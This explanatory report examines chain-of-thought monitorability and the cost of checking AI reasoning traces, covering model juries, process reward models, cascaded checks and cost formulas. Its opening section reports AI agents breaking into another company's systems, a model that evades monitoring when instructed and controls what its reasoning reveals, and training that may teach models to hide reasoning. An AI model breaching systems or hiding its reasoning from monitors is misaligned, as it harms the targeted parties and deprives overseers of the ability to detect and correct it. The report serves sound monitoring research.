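A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it is not completely faithful. If a system writes that it plans to break into a server, an observer can raise an alarm even if the system leaves out other parts of its thinking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's later analysis, which found that an observer of the chains of thought would have alerted OpenAI's security team more than a day before the breach. Davies and Bearman note that this observer was not running at the time. OpenAI made the finding itself and in hindsight, but it concerns a real incident.

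Researchers call this usefulness monitorability and measure it in different ways. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to produce the same answer. Frontier models of the time scored high. But like a check of validity, this method measures how good the text is as an argument, so a complete argument written after the system reached its answer would also score well.

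OpenAI's evaluations of December 2025 measure detection instead. If an observer flags a share a of the cases with a certain behaviour and clears a share b of those without it, the score described by Yan and colleagues is

a × b.

An observer with a = 0.8 and b = 0.9 scores 0.72, one that flags everything scores 0, and a coin flip scores 0.25. Balanced F1 generally gives higher scores for the same shares, so scores from the two measures can't be compared. In its system cards, OpenAI also compares observers that see only the model's actions, only its chain of thought, or everything. The comparison matters because the chain of thought is worth preserving for monitoring only if it reveals something that the actions don't.

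A score of this kind depends on the observer as well as the model it monitors. When Yan and colleagues had four general-purpose models look for specific acts of sabotage in the same set of traces, the scores ranged from 41 to 95 out of 100. A low score can mean either that the evidence is missing from the trace or that the observer failed to recognise it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and has more control over what it writes there. It sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding significantly lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol's "across most output token lengths", even for observers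 that see everything, so shorter outputs alone don't seem to explain the drop.

OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. Better behaviour doesn't make up for worse monitoring, because developers rely partly on monitoring to learn how a model behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and should be considered alongside the limits of monitoring and signs that the model recognises tests.

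More control over the chain of thought is a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself make the text unfaithful. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for such control, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman point out that a model would still have to use this ability to hide something while completing its task.

Other developers report smaller or mixed changes. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models but still finds its reasoning legible and informative. After accounting for length, it finds that the model has no more control over its reasoning text than Gemini 3.1 Pro had. Anthropic reports slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier Mythos model. The companies use different tests and mostly private data, so their results can't be ranked.

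The fall in Astra may have an architectural cause. Korbak and colleagues' 2025 case for monitoring rests partly on long reasoning having to pass through the text. Davies and Bearman report that Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models without any chain of thought, and that the press has attributed this to a "looped" transformer, which can do more reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

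Training can also make stated reasoning less informative, because rewarding a model for acceptable reasoning may, as Lanham warned, teach it to hide the rest. OpenAI keeps chains of thought from automated graders during training to avoid this pressure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) against training chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. The brief treats architecture as a separate risk, which rules about graders cannot remove.

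The forum also declines to recommend that developers publish their models' chains of thought, because public scrutiny might push them to tidy up the text. But like Santano's scanner, an outside observer that sees only a summary can't tell whether an omission comes from the model or the summary. Davies and Bearman propose giving the raw text and relevant details of the architecture to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. These outsiders could then repeat the developers' tests.

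## What does it cost to check a chain of reasoning?

An observer's developer pays once to build it, and each trace it checks adds a running cost. A prompted language model costs little to build, so nearly all the expense is in running it. Providers charge for every token the model reads or writes, and a written token usually costs four or five times as much as a read one.

### The running cost of a language model

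Let R be the total number of tokens the observer reads, W the number it writes in one check, and n the number of checks, or samples. If the prices per token are p_in for reading and p_out for writing, then

cost = R × p_in + n × W × p_out.

If the n checks are separate requests, the observer reads the trace n times, and R includes all n readings. W includes any reasoning the observer writes before its verdict, even if the provider doesn't show it to the customer.

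In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had the open model Nemotron 3 Super write 1,920 solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The average solution had about 154 steps and 13,000 tokens. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens read, so reading a realistic trace of this length once cost about 6.5 cents.

Some observers judge one step at a time and reread everything before it. If the steps are equally long, the total over all 154 is

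(13,000 / 154) × (1 + 2 + … + 154) = 13,000 × 155 / 2 ≈ 1,007,500 tokens,

which costs about $5. A trace with twice as many steps of the same length would need about four times as much reading.

Caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores its work on text it has processed and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Reading the stored text costs a tenth of the normal price for most models, and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1, whose normal price is $10 per million tokens.

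| How the observer reads the trace | Tokens read | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 13,000 | $0.07 | $0.13 |
| Again after every step, without caching | 1,007,500 | $5.04 | $10.08 |
| Again after every step, with caching | 1,007,500 | $0.58 | $0.41 |

The cached figures assume that each check starts within five minutes of the last. All the figures leave out the instructions and the observer's output, and caching doesn't make output cheaper. If Opus 4.6 wrote 500 tokens about each step, its 77,000 tokens of output would cost $1.93, over three times the cost of the cached reading.

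A process reward model avoids the rereading because it can score every step in a single pass. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes another way to avoid it, which is to store a map of which statements in a conversation depend on which others and consult the map instead of the full history. The paper estimates that this starts to save tokens after about 16 questions on the same conversation. The method therefore suits long exchanges that will be queried many times, but not a trace that an observer reads once.

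### Delay

A person or program may have to wait for the verdict before acting, and the token count is a poor predictor of that wait. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) points out that the same number of tokens can take more or less time depending on how the hardware groups requests, whether it can reuse cached work, and whether the model is already loaded.

A model usually takes longer to write text than to read it, so an observer that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is slow. *HALLMARK* (2026) timed models that check whether citations are genuine, a much shorter task than checking a proof. The median check took 1.06 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered directly, and 19.09 seconds with DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out its reasoning first.

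Running checks in parallel adds to the cost but adds little delay. If each check took two seconds, 154 checks run one after another would take over five minutes. The checks on a finished trace could all run at once, but an observer that checks each step before the system continues has to run them in order.

### A jury of cheap models

Wang and colleagues at Amazon tested whether several cheap observers, called jurors, could replace an expensive one. Each juror is a language model that reads the problem, the trace with its steps numbered, and the final answer. It then lists the defects it finds, without seeing the other jurors' work. For each defect, it names the steps involved, explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence and rates the severity as neutral, minor, major or fatal. The prompt tells jurors to leave out criticism so general that it could apply to a different problem.

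The system then combines the lists in one of two ways:

- *Consolidation.* A model receives the trace and all the lists in one further call. It checks each reported defect against the trace, merges duplicates and adds anything the jurors missed. Its instructions are to ignore how many jurors reported a defect and look only at whether the trace supports it.
- *Deliberation.* A moderator, also a language model, chooses a juror and asks it to clarify, defend or concede a point. The juror rereads the trace and replies. The discussion ends when a full round produces no new argument, when the jurors agree, when they start repeating themselves, or when they reach a limit on turns. A defect stands if a majority endorsed it or nobody contested it.

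In deliberation, the moderator never sees the problem or the trace. Wang and colleagues feared that a moderator with its own opinion of the trace could suppress a juror by not calling on it. They didn't test whether hiding the trace helps.

The system checked Hard2Verify's 200 olympiad-level solutions. Its three jurors and its moderator were all copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The table compares this system with a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6. The token and call counts are averages per solution, calculated from the published totals.

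| | Opus 4.6, one pass | Three jurors, consolidation | Three jurors, deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Tokens read | 6,500 | 24,900 | 78,800 |
| Tokens written | 14,500 | 46,400 | 80,500 |
| Cost | $0.396 | $0.033 | $0.062 |
| Balanced F1 for single steps | 73.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, and the deliberating jury scored 82.3. Scores of this kind are uncertain by about three points either way, so the gap is too small to show a difference. Wang and colleagues say the jury costs a fraction of what GPT-5.4 does, but they published a price comparison only for Opus 4.6.

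The deliberating jury used 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 but cost 84% less, because its tokens were much cheaper. At July 2026 list prices, gpt-oss-120b cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.62 per million written, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was therefore 33 times as expensive for reading and 40 times as expensive for writing. The jury read about 12 times as much as Opus 4.6 and wrote 5.5 times as much, so it cost less for both. The jury would lose its cost advantage only if the price of gpt-oss-120b rose more than sixfold relative to that of Opus 4.6.

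Opus 4.6 wrote about seven tokens for every token of the solutions it checked, and this output accounted for 92% of its cost. Shortening the prompt would therefore save little. Limiting the observer's reasoning would save more but would probably make it less accurate, as happened with gpt-oss-120b in Pandit and colleagues' tests.

The jury was more accurate because it found more of the errors. A single gpt-oss-120b juror flagged 52% to 55% of the faulty steps, Opus 4.6 flagged 62%, and the deliberating jury flagged 79%. The jury also raised more false alarms. The reported scores imply that it flagged about 14% of the correct steps, compared with 6% to 7% for a single juror and 10% for Opus 4.6. For someone who has to review every flag by hand, the extra false alarms might outweigh the benefit of finding more errors.

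The gain didn't depend on mixing different models. Panels of five different open models scored about 80 or 81 with deliberation, slightly below the three copies of gpt-oss-120b. The strength of the jurors mattered more, since three copies of the smaller model qwen3.6-27b reached only 72.5. Extra jurors were worth their cost only in some panels. Cutting a panel of small and medium-sized models from five jurors to three lowered its score by 4 points, while a panel that included GPT-5.4 scored about the same with two jurors as with five.

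Deliberation's main drawback is delay. In consolidation, the jurors work at the same time and one more call follows, so there are only two rounds of waiting. In deliberation, about eight calls follow the jurors' first verdicts, mostly one after another, and the exact number isn't known in advance. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable for work such as cleaning training data, but probably too slow for training in which each update must wait for a verdict on the model's latest output.

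### Why did majority voting do poorly?

A majority vote is simpler than either method, but with the three gpt-oss-120b jurors it scored 67.4, no better than a single juror. The jurors seldom flagged exactly the same steps, and a vote discards any error that only one of the three finds. On average, each juror found about 54% of the faulty steps. Voting would have raised that to only 56% even if their mistakes were independent, and in practice it found 52%. In the panel of five small and medium-sized models, most members found fewer than half the errors, and the vote found only 38%.

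Counting a step as faulty if *any* juror flagged it, as in pessimistic verification, worked much better, finding 74% of the faulty steps and scoring 80.2. Three independent jurors would have found about 90%, so the three copies missed many of the same faulty steps, but they differed enough for the extra passes to help.

The union needs no consolidation call, so it should cost about 2.4 cents per solution, compared with 3.3 cents for consolidation, which scored 80.3. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from reading the trace three times and keeping every objection. Deliberation beat the union in four of the six panels that Wang and colleagues compared and lost in the other two. The more expensive methods add a single list without duplicates or contradictions, which is easier for a person or another model to use.

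The experiment also doesn't compare the methods at equal cost. A union of several Opus 4.6 passes might have beaten the jury, though three passes would have cost $1.19 per solution. The result shows that a cheap panel can beat one pass by an expensive model, but not that it would beat every use of that model on the same budget.

### What the jury's score leaves out

The score depends only on whether the jury flagged the right steps, not on its explanations, quoted evidence or severity ratings, so a juror that flagged a faulty step for an invented reason would get full credit.

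The solutions in Hard2Verify are also short, averaging about 2,000 tokens. If the jury's costs rose in proportion to length, deliberation on a 13,000-token trace would cost about $0.40, while writing the trace at gpt-oss-120b's output price would cost less than a cent. Even if the jury's costs didn't rise with length, checking the trace would cost over seven times as much as writing it.

The accuracy advantage was smaller when Wang and colleagues ran the same three jurors on DeltaBench, the test set of long raw chains of thought. Deliberation scored 61.5, compared with 58.4 for Opus 4.6, 61.8 for GPT-5.4 and 61.7 for the plain union. About five of every six sections the jury flagged had no label marking them as wrong or useless, and this many false alarms makes the low price per trace less attractive.

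### Does the jury's feedback help a model correct itself?

Wang and colleagues tested the explanations indirectly with a retry experiment. They used the 1,920 AIME solutions by Nemotron 3 Super, 80.0% of which had the right answer. A different jury, made up of four open models, checked each solution by deliberation. It flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with a wrong answer and 505 of the 1,536 with a right one, 877 in total.

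Nemotron 3 Super then solved each flagged problem again from scratch, under two conditions. In one, it saw its old solution and the numbers of the flagged steps. In the other, it also saw the jury's explanations and severity ratings.

| | Step numbers only | With explanations and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected, of 372 | 146 | 181 |
| Right answers spoiled, of 505 | 27 | 18 |
| Right answers among the flagged solutions (57.6% before) | 71.2% | 76.2% |
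| Right answers among all solutions (80.0% before) | 86.2% | 88.5% |

The explanations seem to have helped, since they were the main difference between the two conditions. The 64 solutions to each problem are not independent, so Wang and colleagues also compared the conditions problem by problem. The average gain from the explanations was 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6.1).

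The rise from 80.0% to 88.5% is harder to interpret. The model never retried a solution without feedback, and a model that is right 80% of the time will correct some of its mistakes by trying again. Some of the explanations also stated the correct value, so part of the benefit may have come from the jurors working it out themselves. The experiment covers one model and 30 problems, and Wang and colleagues don't report what this jury or the retries cost.

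### The cost of human labels

Experts are far more expensive than any of these models. Pandit and colleagues report that annotating Hard2Verify's 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes a step. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, but it could take up to four hours. The 52 annotators could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

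At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, each solution would cost about $128 to label, roughly 2,000 times the cost of the deliberating jury. At the same pace, a 154-step trace would take between 17 and 41 hours to label, depending on whether the work grows with the number of tokens or steps.

Most developers would pay for labelling while building an observer, because they need labels to train it or to measure how often it is right. At $50 an hour, labelling the 200 solutions would cost about $25,500, while running the deliberating jury on all of them cost $12.35. An observer that costs little to run is therefore still expensive to validate in a new field. These labelling costs are probably near the upper end, since easier material should take less time and a developer may not need three rounds of review.

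### Trained scorers, solvers and arithmetic checks

With other methods, more of the cost comes from building the checker. The table's figures come from different tasks and hardware, so they give only a sense of scale.

| Method | Building cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Guidelines and practice rounds | About 2.5 hours per olympiad-level solution |
| Prompted language models | A prompt, plus labelled traces for measuring accuracy | $0.03 to $0.40 per olympiad-level solution |
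| Process reward model | Step labels and training | 34 seconds for 500 competition solutions |
| Probe | Labels and about four GPU-hours for each model it reads | 13 to 14 seconds for the same 500 solutions |
| Solver pipeline | Translation prompts and sometimes a set of formal rules | At least one translation per step, plus solver time |
| Arithmetic check | A short program | 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time per equation |

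**Trained scorers** are cheap to run. Even if the hardware rented for $10 an hour, the process reward model in the table would cost about 0.02 cents per solution. But the best of the six process reward models that Pandit and colleagues tested had a Balanced F1 of 60 on single steps, lower than the score of a single gpt-oss-120b juror.

Labels are the main cost of building a checker, and even automatic labels cost money. *Math-Shepherd*'s method has a solver finish the solution several times from every step. With eight continuations per step, a 154-step trace needs 1,232 continuations. If each is as long as the rest of the original trace, the solver writes about 8 million tokens, which would cost around $5 at gpt-oss-120b's price. That is about three cents a step, far less than paying an expert to label it, though the automatic labels don't measure validity directly.

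**Solver pipelines** still need to run a language model. Feng and colleagues' procedure needs at least 154 translations for a 154-step trace, plus more model output for repeated attempts and missing premises. If each translation is a separate request that includes the earlier steps, the amount of text the model reads also grows as it does for an observer that rereads the trace.

A company can do part of the translation in advance if the rules are fixed. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a commercial service that checks a model's answers against policies the customer has defined. Somebody has to write and test the policy, but every later check can use it. Doing this would be quick for the company's rule about invoices above $500 and take much longer for a tax code. AWS's *API runtime GuardrailUsage* counts usage by the amount of text processed,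 so longer answers use more of the service.

A language model can also write the verifier. *Veritas* (2026) used 97.0 million tokens of input and 2.5 million of output to generate verifiers for 58 agent tasks. Over 90% of the input came from a cache. At Opus 4.6's prices, this would cost roughly $2.50 per task. Whether that is cheap depends on how many attempts at the task each verifier will judge.

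Rule-based checks cost almost nothing to run. *VERITYGATE* (2026) checks a model's explanations against structured data. Checking a typical explanation with 14 claims took about 9 microseconds on one processor core, while having a model write the explanation cost $0.001 to $0.05.

Elimelech and colleagues' equation checker is slower but still takes little processor time. If each of the 154 steps contained one equation, checking them all would take under four seconds of processor time, spread over the time the model spends writing. The main expense is the extra text the model writes after a correction. For Qwen3-30B, this was about 200 tokens per answer, which would cost roughly a hundredth of a cent at gpt-oss-120b's price.

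The checker saves resources, but its check is narrower. Depending on the model, it found a false equation in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it. When it intervened on those answers, the model got 21% to 51% of them right.

### Which prices will date?

The dollar figures for language models will go out of date fastest. Older prices from Anthropic imply that Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, three times the price of Opus 4.6. At Opus 4's prices, the $0.396 pass would have cost $1.19. The cache prices for the newer Opus 5.5 imply a price of $4 per million tokens read.

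The price of a given level of accuracy will probably keep falling, but a developer who always wants the strongest observer may not pay less. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.6. Newer models may also write more before giving a verdict, which would offset part of any fall in the price per token.

Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait to be processed in batches, which would bring an Opus 4.6 pass down to about $0.20. Batching suits independent verdicts and a union of them, but it works poorly for deliberation because each turn has to wait for the one before.

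As models get cheaper, rereading a trace will take the same number of tokens but cost less. An expert will still need as many hours to follow a hard proof, so expert labels will account for a growing share of the cost of an observer.

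## When is checking worth its price?

Whether checking a trace is worth 40 cents depends mostly on how rare serious flaws are and on what happens after an alarm.

### Rare errors

Suppose a company checks 10,000 traces, 1% of which contain a serious flaw. Its observer catches 90% of the flawed traces and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 90 flawed traces and 495 sound ones, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct. Even a 5% false-alarm rate is hard to achieve on long traces, because false alarms on single steps add up.

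To decide whether this is worthwhile, let π be the share of traces with a flaw, b the share of flawed traces that the observer flags, and f the share of sound traces that it flags. Let c be the price of one check, r the price of reviewing an alarm, and L the loss from a missed flaw. Without checking, the expected loss per trace is πL. With checking, the expected cost is

c + r[πb + (1 − π)f] + π(1 − b)L.

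Checking therefore pays if

πbL > c + r[πb + (1 − π)f].

The left side is the loss that checking prevents, and the right side is the price of the check plus the expected price of the review. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every real flaw among the alarms and that fixing the flaws adds no cost.

Take c = $0.40, about the price of one pass by Claude Opus 4.6 over a short olympiad-level solution, and r = $25, which pays for half an hour at $50 an hour. The checks cost $4,000 and the reviews $14,625. Dividing the total by 90 gives $207 per flaw caught, so checking pays if a missed flaw would cost more than that. The answer changes a lot with the share of flawed traces:

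| Share of traces with a flaw | Alarms | Real alarms | Checking pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,350 | 900 (67%) | $42 |
| 1% | 585 | 90 (15%) | $207 |
| 0.1% | 509 | 9 (2%) | $1,860 |

A more reliable system is therefore harder to check profitably, even if the observer stays equally good.

In the 1% case, halving the observer's price lowers the threshold from $207 to $185, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead lowers it to $97. The company could instead have people review all 10,000 traces for $250,000. If they found every flaw, they would catch ten more than the observer and cost about $231,000 more, so full review is better only if a miss costs more than about $23,100.

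If no person reviews the alarms and the system instead tries again for a cent, the threshold falls to about $45, and nearly all of that is the price of the observer. This figure is optimistic, because a retry doesn't always correct a wrong answer and can spoil a right one, as the jury's retry experiment showed. With automatic retries, the observer also has to be weighed against other uses of the same computing budget.

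### More checks or more answers?

The obvious alternative is to have the model solve the problem many times and take the most common answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this majority vote with a generative verifier at equal cost. The same base model wrote the solutions and the checks. With S solutions and V checks of each, they counted the compute as

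C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their trained verifier could write checks twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. Eight solutions with four checks each cost 8 × (1 + 8) = 72 units, which would pay for a vote among 72 solutions.

The verifier looked clearly better than the vote when both used the same number of solutions. With 32 checks per solution, it matched the vote using a quarter as many solutions, but each solution took 65 units of compute, including its checks. Compute in the table is relative to the amount the vote used to reach its best result.

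| Solver and problems | Compute for the verifier to match the vote | Gain with more compute | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition mathematics | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, competition mathematics | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, competition mathematics | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
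| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double the accuracy | 256 times |

The vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions on competition mathematics, so a developer with money left over has to spend it on something else. Checks can then help because a verifier, unlike a vote, can choose a right answer that only a few solutions reached. This is why the verifier's advantage was largest on hard problems.

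Some of the smaller gains are uncertain. The competition mathematics test used 128 problems, so a 1.7% gain is about two problems. The models are also old. Verifier quality mattered a lot, since the trained verifier reached the same accuracy as a prompted one with as little as one-sixteenth of the compute. A much better verifier could beat the vote at a lower compute budget.

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget C between solutions and checks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. A budget 100 times as large should therefore go towards about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks of each. Across models, they conclude that the exponent for solutions should be 1.5 to 2 times the exponent for checks.

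A process reward model uses less compute per check because it generates no text, but it doesn't always improve on a plain vote. In tests by Fadeeva and colleagues, five solutions weighted by the scores of a model trained on mathematics gave 78.0% accuracy on competition mathematics, compared with 76.5% for a plain vote among 25 solutions, which used similar compute. Averaged over five subjects, the vote was more accurate, at 56.2% compared with 54.5% for the weighted solutions.

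Relying too heavily on the scores can be worse than not checking. Fadeeva and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step. Beam search guided by step scores alone had an average accuracy of 46.0%, compared with 47.9% for a single unchecked answer. In two of the three subjects where they varied the budget, accuracy fell as the search grew wider. A wider search has more chances to find a bad step that the observer scores too highly.

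These experiments measure final answers, so they don't show that a vote can replace an observer that checks reasoning. A vote requires answers that can be compared, and proofs and most plans don't have them. It also gives no reason to believe any particular argument. If 90 of 100 traces end with the answer that the $450 invoice needs no signature, all 90 may contain the same invalid inference.

### Which model should do the checking?

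Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much an observer improves a solver's answers. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of answers accepted by the observer that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver tried again until the observer accepted an answer.

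Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the observer accepts 90% of its right answers. If the observer also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) ≈ 82%,

a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the share is 63% and the gain is only 3 points. To check the measure, Lu and colleagues ran 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains matched the real ones better as the number of attempts rose.

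Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, more when it checked another model from the same family, and most when it checked a model from a different family. Stronger models were no better than weaker ones at improving their own answers, and they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. Across families, the observer accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

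A second possible reason strong models gain little from checking themselves is that they already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for another pass by the same model to catch. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

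The pattern might arise partly because a solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, while a strong observer checking weaker models from other families has more room to help. This difference in room for improvement can't explain why observers accepted more wrong answers from similar models, though strong models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. On balance, a developer choosing between two equally good observers should prefer the one less like the solver. The jury of identical models in Wang and colleagues' study doesn't contradict this, because it mostly checked solutions by other companies' models.

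Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but confirming a fact about chemistry takes roughly the same knowledge as recalling it. For factual questions, money may be better spent on a source to consult than on a second model.

### What does it cost to allow no missed errors?

An observer can avoid missing errors by rejecting anything doubtful, but this causes more false alarms. Balcan and colleagues work out how severe this trade-off can be for an observer that learns from its mistakes. The observer reads a trace and names the first faulty step, or says there is none, and an expert then reveals the right answer. The observer starts with a set of candidate rules for judging steps, one of which always agrees with the expert, and discards those that turn out to be wrong.

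Suppose an observer has to learn which of a million candidate rules correctly identifies errors. If misses and false alarms count equally, it can follow the majority of the remaining rules. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 19 mistakes. If the observer must never miss an error, it has to raise an alarm whenever any remaining rule indicates one. A false alarm may then eliminate only one rule, so in the worst case the observer raises 999,999 false alarms before it learns the correct rule.

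Under Balcan and colleagues' general bound, allowing one miss reduces the maximum number of mistakes from 999,999 to 1,413, and allowing two reduces it to 181.

How much it helps to allow the observer some misses depends on the candidates. Suppose exactly one of a million possible steps is faulty and the observer has to learn which. If it accepts everything until the faulty step appears, it makes one mistake. Avoiding that miss could require 999,999 false alarms, so it's only worth doing if a miss is more than 999,999 times as bad as a false alarm. For some puzzles with fixed rules, however, an observer can avoid all misses without making more mistakes overall. For some infinite sets of candidates, the number of false alarms has no limit unless the observer is allowed enough misses.

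Balcan and colleagues then use the observer to improve a weak solver. Suppose the solver has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step whenever the previous steps are correct. Its chance of getting 20 steps right in a row is about one in a million. If a perfect observer checks each step and the solver gets up to ten tries at it, the chance rises to 98%, and the solver writes only about two versions of each step on average.

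A learned observer makes mistakes, so the combined system sometimes produces a wrong trace and sometimes gives up and outputs "I don't know". Missed errors determine the bound on wrong traces, and false alarms make the system give up more often.

Besides assuming that each step can be judged from the problem and the earlier steps, the guarantees require that:

- One of the candidate rules agrees perfectly with the expert. Nobody has shown this for a language model used as an observer.
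- The solver always has a reasonable chance of continuing correctly. Steps must therefore make progress as well as be valid.
- During training, an expert or a complete set of correct traces for each problem supplies the right verdicts.

The bounds also describe the worst possible sequence of traces, so they don't predict how often a real observer will err. They are useful because they show that requiring zero missed errors can be extremely expensive, and that a developer should ask how much allowing one miss would save.

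Balcan and colleagues warn that an observer trained only on a perfect expert's interactions with a solver gets no examples of what happens after an unjustified rejection. The solver may respond with an unusual, faulty step that the observer has not learned to recognise. Training the observer on traces that arise from its own verdicts avoids this.

### Checking only doubtful steps

A developer can save money by checking only the steps most likely to be wrong. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, Qu (2026) tested this on 500 competition mathematics problems with a small solver, Llama 3.2 1B. The solver proposes several possible next steps in a structured format. A program first discards those that break an explicit rule, for instance by using an undefined symbol. A score that takes little compute then ranks the rest, and a process reward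 model checks only the top few. How many it checks depends on how uncertain the choice seems.

| Method | Checks per problem | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Check every proposed step | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Discard rule-breaking steps first | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| Also rank the remaining steps | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Also vary the number of checks | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The full method used 30% fewer checks than beam search, which reached 51.8% accuracy with 64 checks. The paper's abstract gives the saving as 44%, but these counts don't support that. Qu counts only calls to the observer, so the saving in total computation may be smaller. The measure of uncertainty is also debatable, because the formula assigns more checks when the candidates' scores are further apart, even though close scores would seem harder to choose between.

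Another approach is to check only when the model's current best answer changes. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, trained models to write a marker and the new answer at each change. On AIME problems, an observer that read the trace only at those points could cut up to half of the reasoning that served no purpose. In a simulated world with hazards, a rule-based observer that read the proposed actions raised the success rate from 46% to 96%.

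This works well for actions, because an unsafe action is visible when the system proposes it. It works less well for checking validity, because an invalid step may not change the answer. Any method that selects steps by the system's uncertainty has a similar weakness, because it will skip confident errors. The saving also has to be measured for each kind of problem, as Ni and colleagues' probe showed.

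### Cheap checks first

A developer can also run a cheap check on every trace and use an expensive one only where the cheap one is inconclusive. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy of this kind uses two thresholds on the cheap check's score. The system accepts traces with scores beyond one threshold, rejects those beyond the other, and sends those in between to the expensive check.

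A simplified calculation shows where the thresholds come from. Let p be the probability, according to the cheap check, that a trace is flawed. Accepting the trace has an expected cost of pL. Rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R, where R is the cost of discarding a sound trace. If the expensive check costs s and is always right, the system should

- accept if p < s/L,
- reject if p > 1 − s/R, and
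- run the expensive check otherwise.

With s = $25, L = $5,000 and R = $100, the system should accept traces that score below 0.5%, reject those above 75% and pay for the expensive check in between. The scores must be calibrated, so that about one in 200 traces with a score of 0.5% is flawed. Most scores should also be near 0% or 100%, or too many traces will need the expensive check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* also gives a procedure that limits both kinds of error without assuming that the cheap check is accurate. If the cheap check is poor, the system would use the expensive one more often and save less money.

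Return to the company with 10,000 traces, of which 100 are flawed. Suppose it adds a cheap observer at 3 cents a trace that catches 95% of flawed traces and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. The original observer, at 40 cents, then checks only the flagged traces, and people review whatever it flags too. If the two observers err independently, the results are:

| | Original observer alone | Cheap observer first |
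|---|---|---|
| Cheap checks | None | 10,000 ($300) |
| Expensive checks | 10,000 ($4,000) | 2,075 ($830) |
| Alarms for people to review | 585 ($14,625) | About 185 ($4,610) |
| Total cost | $18,625 | About $5,740 |
| Flaws caught, of 100 | 90 | About 86 |

The two-stage system saves almost $12,900 and misses four or five more flaws. It is therefore the better choice unless a missed flaw costs more than about $2,900. Most of the saving comes from fewer human reviews, because a sound trace now reaches a person only if both observers flag it.

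That benefit depends on the observers raising different false alarms. If the cheap observer flagged every sound trace that the original one flags, people would still have to review all 495 false alarms, and the saving would shrink to about $3,000. Shared misses do less harm. If the original observer would also have missed the five flaws that the cheap one misses, adding the first stage causes no extra misses.

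The first stage has to catch nearly everything, because nobody looks again at the traces it passes. An equation checker would therefore make a poor first stage on its own, since it can't detect a wrong plan.

### Checking a sample

Checking a random 5% of the traces costs a twentieth as much as checking all of them, but it also catches only a twentieth as many flaws. In the simple model above, checking a sample of similar traces is therefore worth the cost only if checking all of them is.

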